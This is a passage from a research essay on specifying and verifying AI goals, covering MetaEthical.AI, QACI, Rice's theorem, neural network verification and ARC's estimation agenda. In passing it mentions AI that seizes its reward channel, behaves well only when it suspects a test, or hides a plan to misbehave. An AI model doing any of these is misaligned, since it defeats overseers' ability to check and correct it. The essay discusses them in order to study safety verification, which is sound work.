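June Ku, who had worked in academic philosophy, set out in 2019 to replace such phrases with code. MetaEthical.AI is a goal function written in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. Ku had more experience with programming than with writing mathematics, and a compiler would catch some errors. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. A causal model describes how each part of a system affects the others, so one can use it to work out what would happen if something were different.

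From these inputs, the code constructs a goal for the AI in four stages.

1. It finds the decision algorithm that each brain implements. The algorithm's steps have to match the brain's causal processes, and it should give a short description of how the brain would respond to every possible input. It should also make the person as coherent and rational as possible, a requirement that Ku calls charity.
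2. It gives meaning to the person's beliefs and desires. The simplest mental states refer only to a sensation that is occurring. More complicated ones combine these through logic and causation, as in "whatever is causing this sensation".
3. It works out each person's *rational utility function*, meaning what the person would come to value after making better decisions by their own standards.
4. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, it then applies a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's utilities into one ranking.

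The charity requirement is needed to choose between accounts of an agent's desires that fit its behaviour equally well. Suppose Fred sees the diamond in box B and takes that box. He may want diamonds and do what he expects to get him one, or he may hate diamonds and always do what he expects to like least. Both accounts predict the same choice in every situation, so we can't tell from his behaviour which is correct. Charity selects the first because that account makes Fred rational.

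In the third stage, the code averages over many ways a person's thinking might continue. It gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and less to those in which noise, bias or mere association changes the values. Suppose Fred wants revenge on a neighbour, and his thinking could continue in three ways. In the first he reflects carefully and rates revenge at −10, in the second he hardly thinks about it and rates it at +2, and in the third a head injury leaves him rating it at +10. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, the average is −4.4, so his rational utility function gives revenge a negative value. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a phrase like "what Fred would want on reflection" can be turned into a calculation.

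Mitchell Porter, an early reader, expected to find functions that stood for computations nobody knew how to perform, such as mapping a brain to the values of its rational self. When Ku asked for an example, Porter quoted two notes from the main program, one about matching brains to decision algorithms and one about mapping brains to rational values. Those notes are English comments beside the code, and Ku answered that the code itself defines both operations, using the brain's responses to all possible inputs. The only part Ku knew to be uncomputable was Kolmogorov complexity, which measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces something, and a finite approximation could replace it.

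Porter had not identified an undefined function, so Ku had the stronger argument. But a complete definition can still contain mistakes. Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones in simple cases, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to run on a real one. The tests had exposed mostly minor bugs. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be minor too, but the harder procedures were still mostly untested.

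Another critic questioned the idea that a brain's beliefs and desires are whatever best explains its behaviour. A being that knew all of physics could predict the brain perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires, so the critic asked who the explanation was supposed to be best for. The critic also described a simple thermostat that opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell from the thermostat alone whether its goal is to warm or cool the room, because the switch could control a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that such a simple system refers only to its own sensory state, and that a mind can refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes its sensations. The dispute remains unresolved, but it concerns a specific clause of a definition, which critics of extrapolated volition usually don't have.

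### QACI

Another attempt avoids interpreting brains. In 2023 Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, published a mathematical goal called QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It is defined by the answer that a particular person would have given to a particular question that nobody ever asks.

1. A person stores a very large, unique file on a computer. Some time later, the same person would be able to store an answer.
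2. The formula considers every universe that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and locates the file in them.
3. It replaces the file with a question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions, and works out how that altered world would have developed.
4. It finds the answer that the person would have stored in that world.
5. It reads this answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1.
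6. It combines the scores from all the universes and locations it considered. The AI then takes an action that it expects to score highly.

Suppose the world consists of eight digits, 01101001, and the file to be replaced is 10. One function splits the world into the file and everything else, and another recombines them. If the file is in the fifth and sixth places, replacing it with 01 gives the world 01100101. But 10 also occurs in the third and fourth places, so the formula doesn't determine which pair is the file. A real file therefore has to be long enough never to occur twice by chance. The answer also carries a signature computed from both the question and the answer, so that unrelated data isn't counted as a reply. Leake and Persson set the signature's length at 2³¹ binary digits, about 268 megabytes, and the original file has to be longer than that.

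The answer can contain further questions, so a person who can't work out a good scoring rule in one sitting could pass notes to another imagined version of the same interval, and so on for as much deliberation as the problem requires.

Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, and they marked several they had not. They wrote some definitions with a symbol that means "maybe define this way". For example, they weren't sure whether to average the scores from different universes or to use a bargaining method that would discourage threats. The signature depends on a function that must take a lot of computation, and they listed the properties they wanted it to have but didn't construct it. They also worried that a hostile agent might plant copies of the file elsewhere to substitute its own answers. To reduce this risk, the formula favours the copy closest in time.

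The largest gap is a program they call "AI", which takes a scoring rule and returns an action it predicts will score well. They don't describe how it does so, and could leave this open because their subject was the goal. The essay *Formal alignment* describes the aim as finding a goal for which the question "will maximizing this produce desirable outcomes?" has an objective answer, whatever does the maximising. Such a goal would settle very little about an AI's architecture, much as Hoare's specification allowed both repeated subtraction and long division. It does require the machine to have a part that accepts a formula as its goal, which ordinary language models lack.

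### Four tests for a reader

These cases suggest some tests that a reader can apply without being able to build the AI.

1. Trace each term through its definition until only the stated inputs are left. This is where Karnofsky's outline fails, at F, G and H.
2. Replace every suggestive name with a neutral one, and see whether someone who has never heard the English version could still work out what the system does.
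3. Try to derive a bad consequence. If nothing bad follows from an account under any circumstances, the likeliest reason is that nothing definite follows from it at all.
4. Ask where a critic would point. A critic of a precise account can name the line that is wrong, and its author can't answer that the line was never meant that way.

The third test comes from Yudkowsky's experience with people who proposed AI designs. When he explained how a design would go wrong, most of them replied that of course they hadn't meant that, so he preferred to put the objection to a neutral judge instead. Hutter was a rare exception, because he had defined AIXI so exactly that he could see for himself that it would seize its reward channel.

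| Account | Definitions end in stated inputs | Survives renaming | Bad consequences follow | A critic can name the faulty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI outline | No | Only the search loop | Only once someone defines F, G and H | Only by naming what is missing |
| Extrapolated volition | No, examples stand in for definitions | A few general rules | Only informally | Rarely |
| MetaEthical.AI | Apparently yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
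| QACI | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes, and some lines carry a warning |

A designer can cheat on the first test by hiding the problem in the inputs. "Maximise U, where U is an input that contains humanity's true values" has no undefined terms, but nobody can supply U. Ku's inputs have a milder version of this problem. At the resolution of the brain map that Dickson mentioned, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes, and it would show only the brain's structure, not a causal model of how it works. Ku intends any practical version to use approximations. Anyone with a proof about the ideal goal would then also need to prove how far the approximation can stray from it, and nobody has supplied that proof.

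### Precise and wrong

A goal of maximising the number of paperclips would pass every test if it included an exact physical definition of a paperclip. QACI would also pass, even if the wrong person were answering its questions. The formula transmits that person's judgement without improving it. QACI's supporters say openly that if the person wanted only to make diamonds, the AI would make diamonds.

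The choice of social welfare function raises the same problem. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 4. The first policy is better if we add the utilities, by 10 to 8, but the second is better if we compare the worst-off person under each, by 4 to 1. Both rules are exact, and people have argued for centuries about which is fairer. Writing the rule in setlX forces the programmer to choose one, but it doesn't settle that argument.

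A precise definition can also refer to the wrong thing. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that efforts to align AI tend to treat people's preferences as expressions of their values, an assumption that philosophers increasingly question. A smoker who wants to quit may still choose a cigarette every time one is offered. An AI that defined the smoker's good by these choices would have a precise goal, but it would supply cigarettes. Ku's third stage is meant to handle such cases by following the smoker's own standards for what to want.

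But those standards may be bad. One of Ku's readers worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their competition for status, and that many people might want to protect their present views from further reflection. Ku replied that the code follows only the changes that come from correct reasoning, and so excludes the influence of status. This works if a person's deepest standards favour open inquiry. If someone's deepest standard is loyalty to a doctrine, correct reasoning from that standard may preserve the doctrine, and the code will output it as the person's rational value.

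Ku suggested a check on the theory as a whole. Since the code includes a theory of meaning, we could use it to work out what people mean by "ought" and compare the result with the ethical theory built into the AI. This could expose some mismatches, but not an error in the theory of meaning, because the check relies on that theory.

### Could an AI be Friendly without a formula?

Some critics think the search for a formula is unnecessary. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore considered scenarios in which an AI meant to make people happy puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. He argued that such an AI would be incoherent and, much like Amodei and Steinhardt, thought that a machine so confused about happiness would never become powerful. He expected it to notice the fault in its design and correct it, probably becoming safer.

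As Yudkowsky replied to Amodei and Steinhardt, an AI can know what its programmers meant by "happiness" and still act on the criterion they wrote. Knowing that they meant something else would not conflict with the AI's goal. It would correct the mismatch only if it already had some reason to care what they meant. The programmers can't rely on the finished superintelligence to supply this reason, because they have to write the first version before the superintelligence exists.

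The point about the first version assumed that it would be too simple to understand an instruction like "be Friendly", but language models can now understand such instructions. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* observed that they already have good factual knowledge of human values. Builders can therefore refer to those values in ordinary English and train a model to act on what it understands, as AI companies do with their prose specifications. The same participant added that the machine has to care about the right goal and nothing else. Loosemore's optimism is more plausible than it was, but a model's understanding of the instruction is not evidence that training produced the right motive.

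A proof that an AI is Friendly needs an exact statement of what Friendliness means. An AI might be Friendly without such a formula, just as a person can be kind without a definition of kindness, but anyone who thinks the formula is unnecessary has to find other evidence that the AI is Friendly.

Other critics think a formula is impossible. One, objecting to Orthogonal's programme, argued that people make moral judgements by recognising countless faint patterns that no simple formula could capture. The critic saw no reason to trust an AI's decisions to a formula that couldn't guide the critic's own. This is a strong objection to any short list of moral rules. It is weaker against Ku and against Leake and Persson, because a short description can refer to something very complicated, as "whatever this person would write after a month's thought" does in nine words.

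A formula can also be complex. A neural network trained to score actions as people would is a formula with billions of numbers, and every step of its arithmetic stays exactly defined even if its terms are renamed. A critic can find an action that the network scores wrongly, but can seldom identify the number responsible.

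## Whether a trained neural network can be verified

A neural network is an exact formula, however many numbers it contains, so in principle people can prove things about it. Some computer scientists have argued from Henry Rice's theorem that nobody could ever prove an advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky instead concluded from it that engineers should build only programs they can understand.

### No program can judge every program

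Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it multiplies two numbers". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can work out, for every program T and input I, whether T ever stops when run on I. Suppose somebody had a perfect test for multiplication programs.

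1. Take any T and I, and write a new program M. When M receives two numbers, it first runs T on I, then ignores the result and multiplies the numbers.
2. If T stops on I, M goes on to multiply. If T never stops, M never answers.
3. So M passes the test exactly when T stops on I. The test would solve the problem that Turing proved no program can solve, so there is no such test.

The same construction works for other properties. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied it to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). Their version of M runs T on I and then carries out an instruction that harms people, so a perfect test for harmful programs could also be used to tell whether T stops. They concluded that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because it could run any program and its input could be as complex as the world.

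This conclusion doesn't follow. Rice proved that no test is right about every program, which leaves room for proofs about particular programs. If T is Hoare's division program and I is the pair 17 and 5, we can prove that T stops and that M will do harm. A test can also be useful if it leaves some cases undecided. The insulin pump's verifier rejected some harmless doses, and a verifier for programs could likewise reject any program that came without a proof. Proofs are also possible for a machine that can run any program. The seL4 kernel can run any program that fits in memory, and it has been proved to follow its specification whatever those programs do.

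Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs. They thought a superintelligence couldn't belong to one, because programmers would write it in a general-purpose language and it would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors. But seL4's programmers used a general-purpose language, and Hoare's proof covers infinitely many inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't show that a proof about a superintelligence is too hard for anyone to find, though it may well be.

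One of their comparisons illustrates the difference. For a certain kind of simple program, no general method can find, at every size, the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, the answer for one small size was still unproved because nobody had shown that about 40 remaining programs run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration proved the answer for that size, using a proof assistant to check the work.

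An essay on the blog Nintil based another impossibility argument on the work of Shane Legg. Legg had shown that powerful predictors must be complex, and that mathematical analysis can't discover the most powerful ones because of Gödel's results on what formal systems can prove. The blogger suggested that a proof of Friendliness might be impossible for similar reasons. A reader replied that such a proof can assume the AI is powerful and show only that it is safe. The pump's guarantee likewise doesn't cover ability. The blogger later became more optimistic.

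### Building from proven parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test works for every AI. They argue that builders should start with a finite set of parts and operations that provably have the desired property, and build only what these can produce. This still allows infinitely many AIs, and the record of how builders assembled each one proves that it has the property.

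Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in an online discussion that any theory of Friendliness should yield a system of checkable proofs for some restricted class of programs. If the theory identifies which rewrites of a program preserve Friendliness, a proof can consist of a program already known to be Friendly and a list of permitted rewrites that turn it into the new one. A simple checker can follow the list without analyzing what either program does.

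This is a provability requirement, and its usefulness depends on whether the property survives when builders combine parts. The guarantee of stopping usually survives. A network with a finite number of layers always finishes its calculation, because each layer does. But an AI agent runs a network in a loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that the loop may never end unless its builders limit the number of rounds. Harmlessness survives less reliably, since two doses of insulin can each be safe alone but dangerous together. Melo and colleagues don't identify a set of operations that preserves alignment in general. Their most practical design uses a judge to check each output, much like the gatekeepers of Guaranteed Safe AI.

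Each step of ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on some examples. These steps aren't a sequence of permitted rewrites either, and nobody has shown that they preserve anything like Friendliness, so a verifier has to work with the finished weights.

A single finite network could in principle be checked by trying every input, so Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying it. But a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, which allows 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ different images. Verifiers therefore have to check enormous numbers of inputs at once.

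### Bounding what a network can output

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Consider a very small network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

If a is 0.7 and b is 0.2, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0. In general, y is the distance between a and b, so it cannot exceed 1.

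*Bound propagation* computes limits on a network's output from limits on its inputs, working through the network one operation at a time. In its simplest form, it tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Here a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(b − a), so y is at most 2.

This bound is correct but twice the true maximum. The first term reaches 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, and the second only when a is 0 and b is 1. The method treats the terms separately, so it allows for both reaching 1 at once.

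The slack can grow quickly with depth. Suppose a second layer takes the outputs of two such networks, with separate inputs, and calculates the distance between them in the same way. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the new distance is at most 1. But the method uses a limit of 2 for each output, which gives a limit of 4 for the distance. Each further layer of this kind doubles the limit, so after ten layers it is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

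One remedy is *branching*, which splits the inputs into cases and bounds each separately. If a is at least b, the second term is 0 and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first term is 0 and y is again at most 1. Two cases are enough here, but a network with 300 ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁹⁰.

A verifier can avoid many of these cases by keeping track of how quantities depend on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1) ÷ 2, a straight line that touches it at both ends. Applying this to both terms gives

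y ≤ (a − b + 1) ÷ 2 + (b − a + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.

The a's and b's cancel, which gives the exact maximum without branching. The best current tools use straight-line bounds like these and branch only where the result is still too loose.

### What verifiers can handle

Each year researchers compare these tools in a competition. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find one that breaks it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the condition in 1,982 cases and found counterexamples in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's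 coding agent, Claude Code.

The people who proposed these problems chose many of them to be difficult but feasible within a time limit, often a minute or two, so these figures don't mean that verifiers can answer 94% of the questions people might ask about networks. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), less than a thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion. One set of problems used two transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, with around 70,000 parameters each.

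How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, its structure, the number of inputs and the range over which they can vary. Some of the competition's networks have up to 67 million parameters, but only two inputs and a structure that allows fast specialised methods.

Most of the problems concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For example, a verifier might prove that a picture of a cat keeps its label if each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 1. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original, and a person still has to say that the original shows a cat.

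One set of problems, closer to AI safety, concerns small classifiers that recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human or asking it for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier takes the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains a sentence and various rewordings of it, and tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

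The problems most like Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness involve controllers. A network marks certain states of a simple machine as safe. The verifier tries to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rules and that the controller never moves the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together these prove an invariant that holds however long the controller runs. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the machine's state. The proof can cover what happens next because the problem includes the equations for how the machine moves. Friendliness would require a similar description of how the human world changes.

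The verifiers can also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. When a tool reports that a condition always holds, the competition's organisers don't yet require a proof that a separate program could check, though they want to in the long term.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

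A general-purpose verifier works from a network's weights, without an explanation of the algorithm they carry out. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the algorithm that training has produced, and a good explanation might make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

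The researchers inspected the weights and found that the transformers use *attention*, a mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the answer. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its influence by about 3.4, so 63 has around 41 times as much influence as 60. The transformer then copies the number with the most influence.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the simplest proof tries them all. A shorter one uses the structure of the transformer to show that, if it is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related sequences with four. Still shorter proofs rely on the full explanation and assume the worst about everything it leaves out. The researchers tried 102 strategies in all, and these four results show the trade-off:

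| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a better way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding part of the structure made the proof about four million times shorter, while the accuracy it could guarantee fell by less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowered the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points. The transformers' actual accuracy did not change.

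Much of the difficulty came from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of numbers, and the explanation describes each table with only a small error. In practice these errors mostly don't build up. But the researchers had no short explanation of why, so a proof that simplified each table separately had to assume the worst combination. Its error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. This is the problem of y ≤ 2 again, but harder to fix, because there may be no simple pattern that makes the errors cancel.

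These guarantees concern average accuracy, which is a weak basis for safety. A guarantee of 95.3% still allows errors on almost 800,000 sequences. That might be acceptable when the task is to pick the largest number, but an AI that behaved well on 95.3% of its inputs could do terrible things on the rest.

Researchers have since written compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and more general operations of the same kind. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses such proofs to measure how good an explanation is. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper proposes using a *crosscoder*, a second model that breaks a network's internal activity into features shared across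 its layers, but leaves a formal compact proof based on its findings to future work. AI that can write proofs might ease this bottleneck, but it wouldn't remove the noise, which isn't caused by a shortage of labour.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines interpretability with bound propagation. When a researcher observes what a transformer attends to on one input, the method can certify statements about its attention over a limited range of similar inputs. This makes explanations more trustworthy, but it doesn't certify what the model will do.

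### Explanations weaker than proof

If proofs fail because they must assume the worst about noise, one option is to drop that assumption. ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to use a network's weights to produce estimates that are usually accurate but not guaranteed.

The network that calculates the distance between a and b shows how this can work. Suppose both inputs are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Then a − b has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1/6. If we treat a − b as following a bell curve with the same average and spread, a standard formula gives an average distance of √(1/6) × √(2/π), or about 0.326. The true average is 1/3, so we get an estimate about 2% too low without running the network. But the calculation puts no limit on how large the error could have been.

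Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply a more refined version of this calculation to a network layer by layer. Besides averages and spreads, they track how quantities vary together and how far their distributions depart from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods beat random sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that a version of the method beats sampling on sufficiently wide networks, under certain conditions. The advantage over sampling grew as the events being estimated became rarer. This matters for safety because testers may need an impractical number of trials before they see a rare failure.

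The networks in these experiments were untrained and had random weights. Training creates patterns in the weights, and a hidden tendency to deceive would be one of them, so an estimate that works for random weights might miss it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Competing with sampling* why it made beating random sampling its main goal. It wants "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Another ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, illustrates this with prime factors. Suppose we want to know whether numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count. Sampling would suggest that even counts exceed odd ones by about 4% across the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that even and odd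 counts are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. It includes the excess of 40 already found but expects no excess among the unchecked numbers, so its estimate for the whole range is almost zero. When the post appeared, nobody had proved this presumption of independence, though it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

An AI is dangerous if it behaves well only when it suspects a test. ARC therefore hopes to record each new pattern that forms in a network during training, and use these records to estimate how often the finished AI would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the AI to lower that estimate.

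ARC gives a reason to watch a network's training as well as inspect the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this thoroughly, inspecting them would in practice reveal nothing beyond the network's input-output behavior. This is a more practical worry than Rice's theorem because it applies to a single finished program, though nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such weights.

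Much of the plan is still missing. According to the June 2026 post, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a learned pattern into a better estimate. ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good an AI's outputs are, which is the most neglected part of the agenda, according to the post.

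Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended a series of critical posts by a former ARC researcher, David Matolcsi. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that any explanation of a large network has to leave out most details that don't affect performance. A secret plan to misbehave later might be one of those details, and the critic saw no way to ensure that the explanation included it. Somebody who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most of these questions. A fully worked example on a trained network would be better evidence than this reply, and ARC has itself called continued failure to find good simple examples "a huge red flag" in a post.

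### Redesign the network or extract a program

A developer who can't verify an ordinary network can train one that is easier to verify. In *certified training*, the training process rewards a network for provable bounds as well as correct answers. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that classify small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 out of 255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The verifier could prove that it would stay correct under any such change for 66.0% of the pictures. For a network trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of such pictures correctly.

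A wider network raised accuracy at the smaller tolerance to 85.4%, but the provable share dropped to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. So even when developers train for verification, a more capable network can be harder to verify. Developers also give up a lot of accuracy for a much weaker guarantee than the seL4 team got while giving up very little speed.

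The other response is to extract what the network has learned and write it as ordinary code. For the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, this is easy once someone understands them. A one-line program gives the right answer on every sequence, has a trivial proof, and makes the network unnecessary. The researchers needed 34 million operations to guarantee 95.3% accuracy for the network itself. The automated tool in Tegmark's example extracted a program for addition, and Gross and colleagues mention that Michaud and colleagues automatically turned very small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, into programs.

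Extraction is the better choice when a short program exists and people can say exactly what it should do. The network then only has to discover the algorithm, and its weights can be messy because the finished system doesn't use them. Mathematics and some kinds of control software fit this description, but recognising a cat probably doesn't, because it depends on many small pieces of evidence. A faithful program for that task might be as long and unreadable as the network, and a proof would still need a definition of a cat.

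For perception, then, developers have only redesigned networks and modest guarantees such as local robustness. They could still extract the parts of an AI that choose its actions or approve its rewrites of itself, where Yudkowsky most wanted proof. But ordinary training doesn't keep those parts separate, so developers would probably have to build the AI with that separation from the start.

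## What a proof leaves unproved, and what would count as verification

Suppose the builders of an AI separate the part that approves its rewrites, write that part as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets its specification. To conclude that the AI is Friendly, they still need evidence that the specification captures what people want, that a physical machine runs the code as written, and that the proof's model of the world is accurate.

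### The chain and its trusted base

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof takes for granted. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, listed five ways a verified program can still fail. The machine may break down, or its manual may describe it wrongly. The compiler may mistranslate the program into the machine's instructions. The program that checks the proof may be faulty. And the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

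A program that acts on the world also depends on what its designers assumed about the world, and someone has to check everything again after a change. For the insulin pump, the whole chain looks like this:

| Link | Question for the pump | Possible evidence | What stays in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | Is "never below 4" what the patient needs? | Reviews, examples, attempts to derive bad consequences | The reviewers' judgement |
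| Specification to design | If the model is right, does the dosing rule keep glucose at 4 or above? | Formal proof | The axioms and the proof checker |
| Design to code | Does the program follow the dosing rule? | Formal proof, and tests of any unproved parts | Libraries and connecting code without proofs |
| Code to running machine | Does the chip carry out the program? | A verified compiler, hardware tests | Manufacture, wear, tampering |
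| World model to world | Does a unit of insulin lower glucose by 1 to 3? | Measurements, and predictions compared with results | That future patients resemble those measured |
| All of these after a change | Does a new sensor upset any earlier answer? | New proofs and tests | That somebody noticed everything the change affects |

A formal proof can show that code meets its specification. It can show how the machine running the code will behave only as far as engineers have an accurate mathematical description of that machine. It can't establish what anyone intended or how patients respond to insulin.

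### What the author of a specification forgot

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described a programmer who wants to factor numbers. The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. After the programmer adds the condition that neither answer may be 1, the next version could return −1 and −14, again with a valid proof. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible.

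Smith's programmer finds the omission by running the program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar omission by deliberately breaking a program. They studied three systems with machine-checked proofs, in each of which several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service. One of them, IronFleet, had code that recognised duplicate requests, so that a request that arrived twice took effect only once. They disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program because the specification had never required the protection.

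They confirmed this by deriving a bad consequence from the specification itself. They combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved by machine that a single operation might leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They had promised *linearizability*, a standard property of such systems, which they understood not to include ignoring duplicates. Specialists had disagreed about a technical term in their own field, so people would probably disagree about "humanity's good" too. Both methods would also work on a formal account of Friendliness, but somebody would have to recognise the bad consequence, and a subtly bad future is harder to recognise as wrong than a counter that jumps to a random value.

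*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) points out that no formal method can remove this difficulty, because people start with an informal requirement and end with a formal program, so they must take an informal step somewhere. The paper also argues that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in mind, or change the specification to suit the program. An AI that writes both could put the same misunderstanding into each, and the proof would still succeed.

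Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, even a perfect proof that the software met its requirements would have prevented very few of those accidents.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues argued mainly that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not just because somebody has written a proof. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group published contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the American result.

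Proofs about programs are long and shallow, so De Millo and colleagues expected that nobody would read them and that no process for correcting them could develop. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" and that a verifier would never accept a real system of any size.

The verification of the seL4 kernel has since shown that they were wrong about real systems. Their point about reading was better, but it applies mainly to proofs that people check by hand. Nobody has to read the seL4 proof if a trustworthy program has checked it. McCarthy considered the objection that somebody must then verify the checker, and the checker's checker, without end. He answered that a widely used checker is a single program, so it is worth having people scrutinize it closely, and that it can also check proofs about itself. He admitted that this isn't conclusive, but he thought a bug was unlikely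 to be one that made the checker wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness.

Leslie Lamport objected at the time in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later commented that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations, but had compared a sensible engineering approach that used no verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Human review and formal verification can work together, since people can still read and argue about the checker and the specification, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

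Muehlhauser drew a related conclusion for MIRI in 2013, writing that no system can be provably safe, secure or Friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the specification captures everything that matters or that the proof contains no error. Both failures have happened in cryptography. Rabin's specification left out an attack. In 2007 another group published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof that contained an undetected error, and two years later other researchers showed how to break the scheme easily.

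A proof checker should catch an error like that, but the tools around the checker can fail too. IronFleet came with a prover (the program that searches for proofs) that crashed because it was packaged with the wrong libraries. A separate tool that managed the process read the first message, which reported no errors, and stopped before reaching the one about the crash. As a result, it accepted every program, including those that asserted something plainly false. The verifier's core was not at fault, and the developers fixed the problem by having the tool look for the crash message first.

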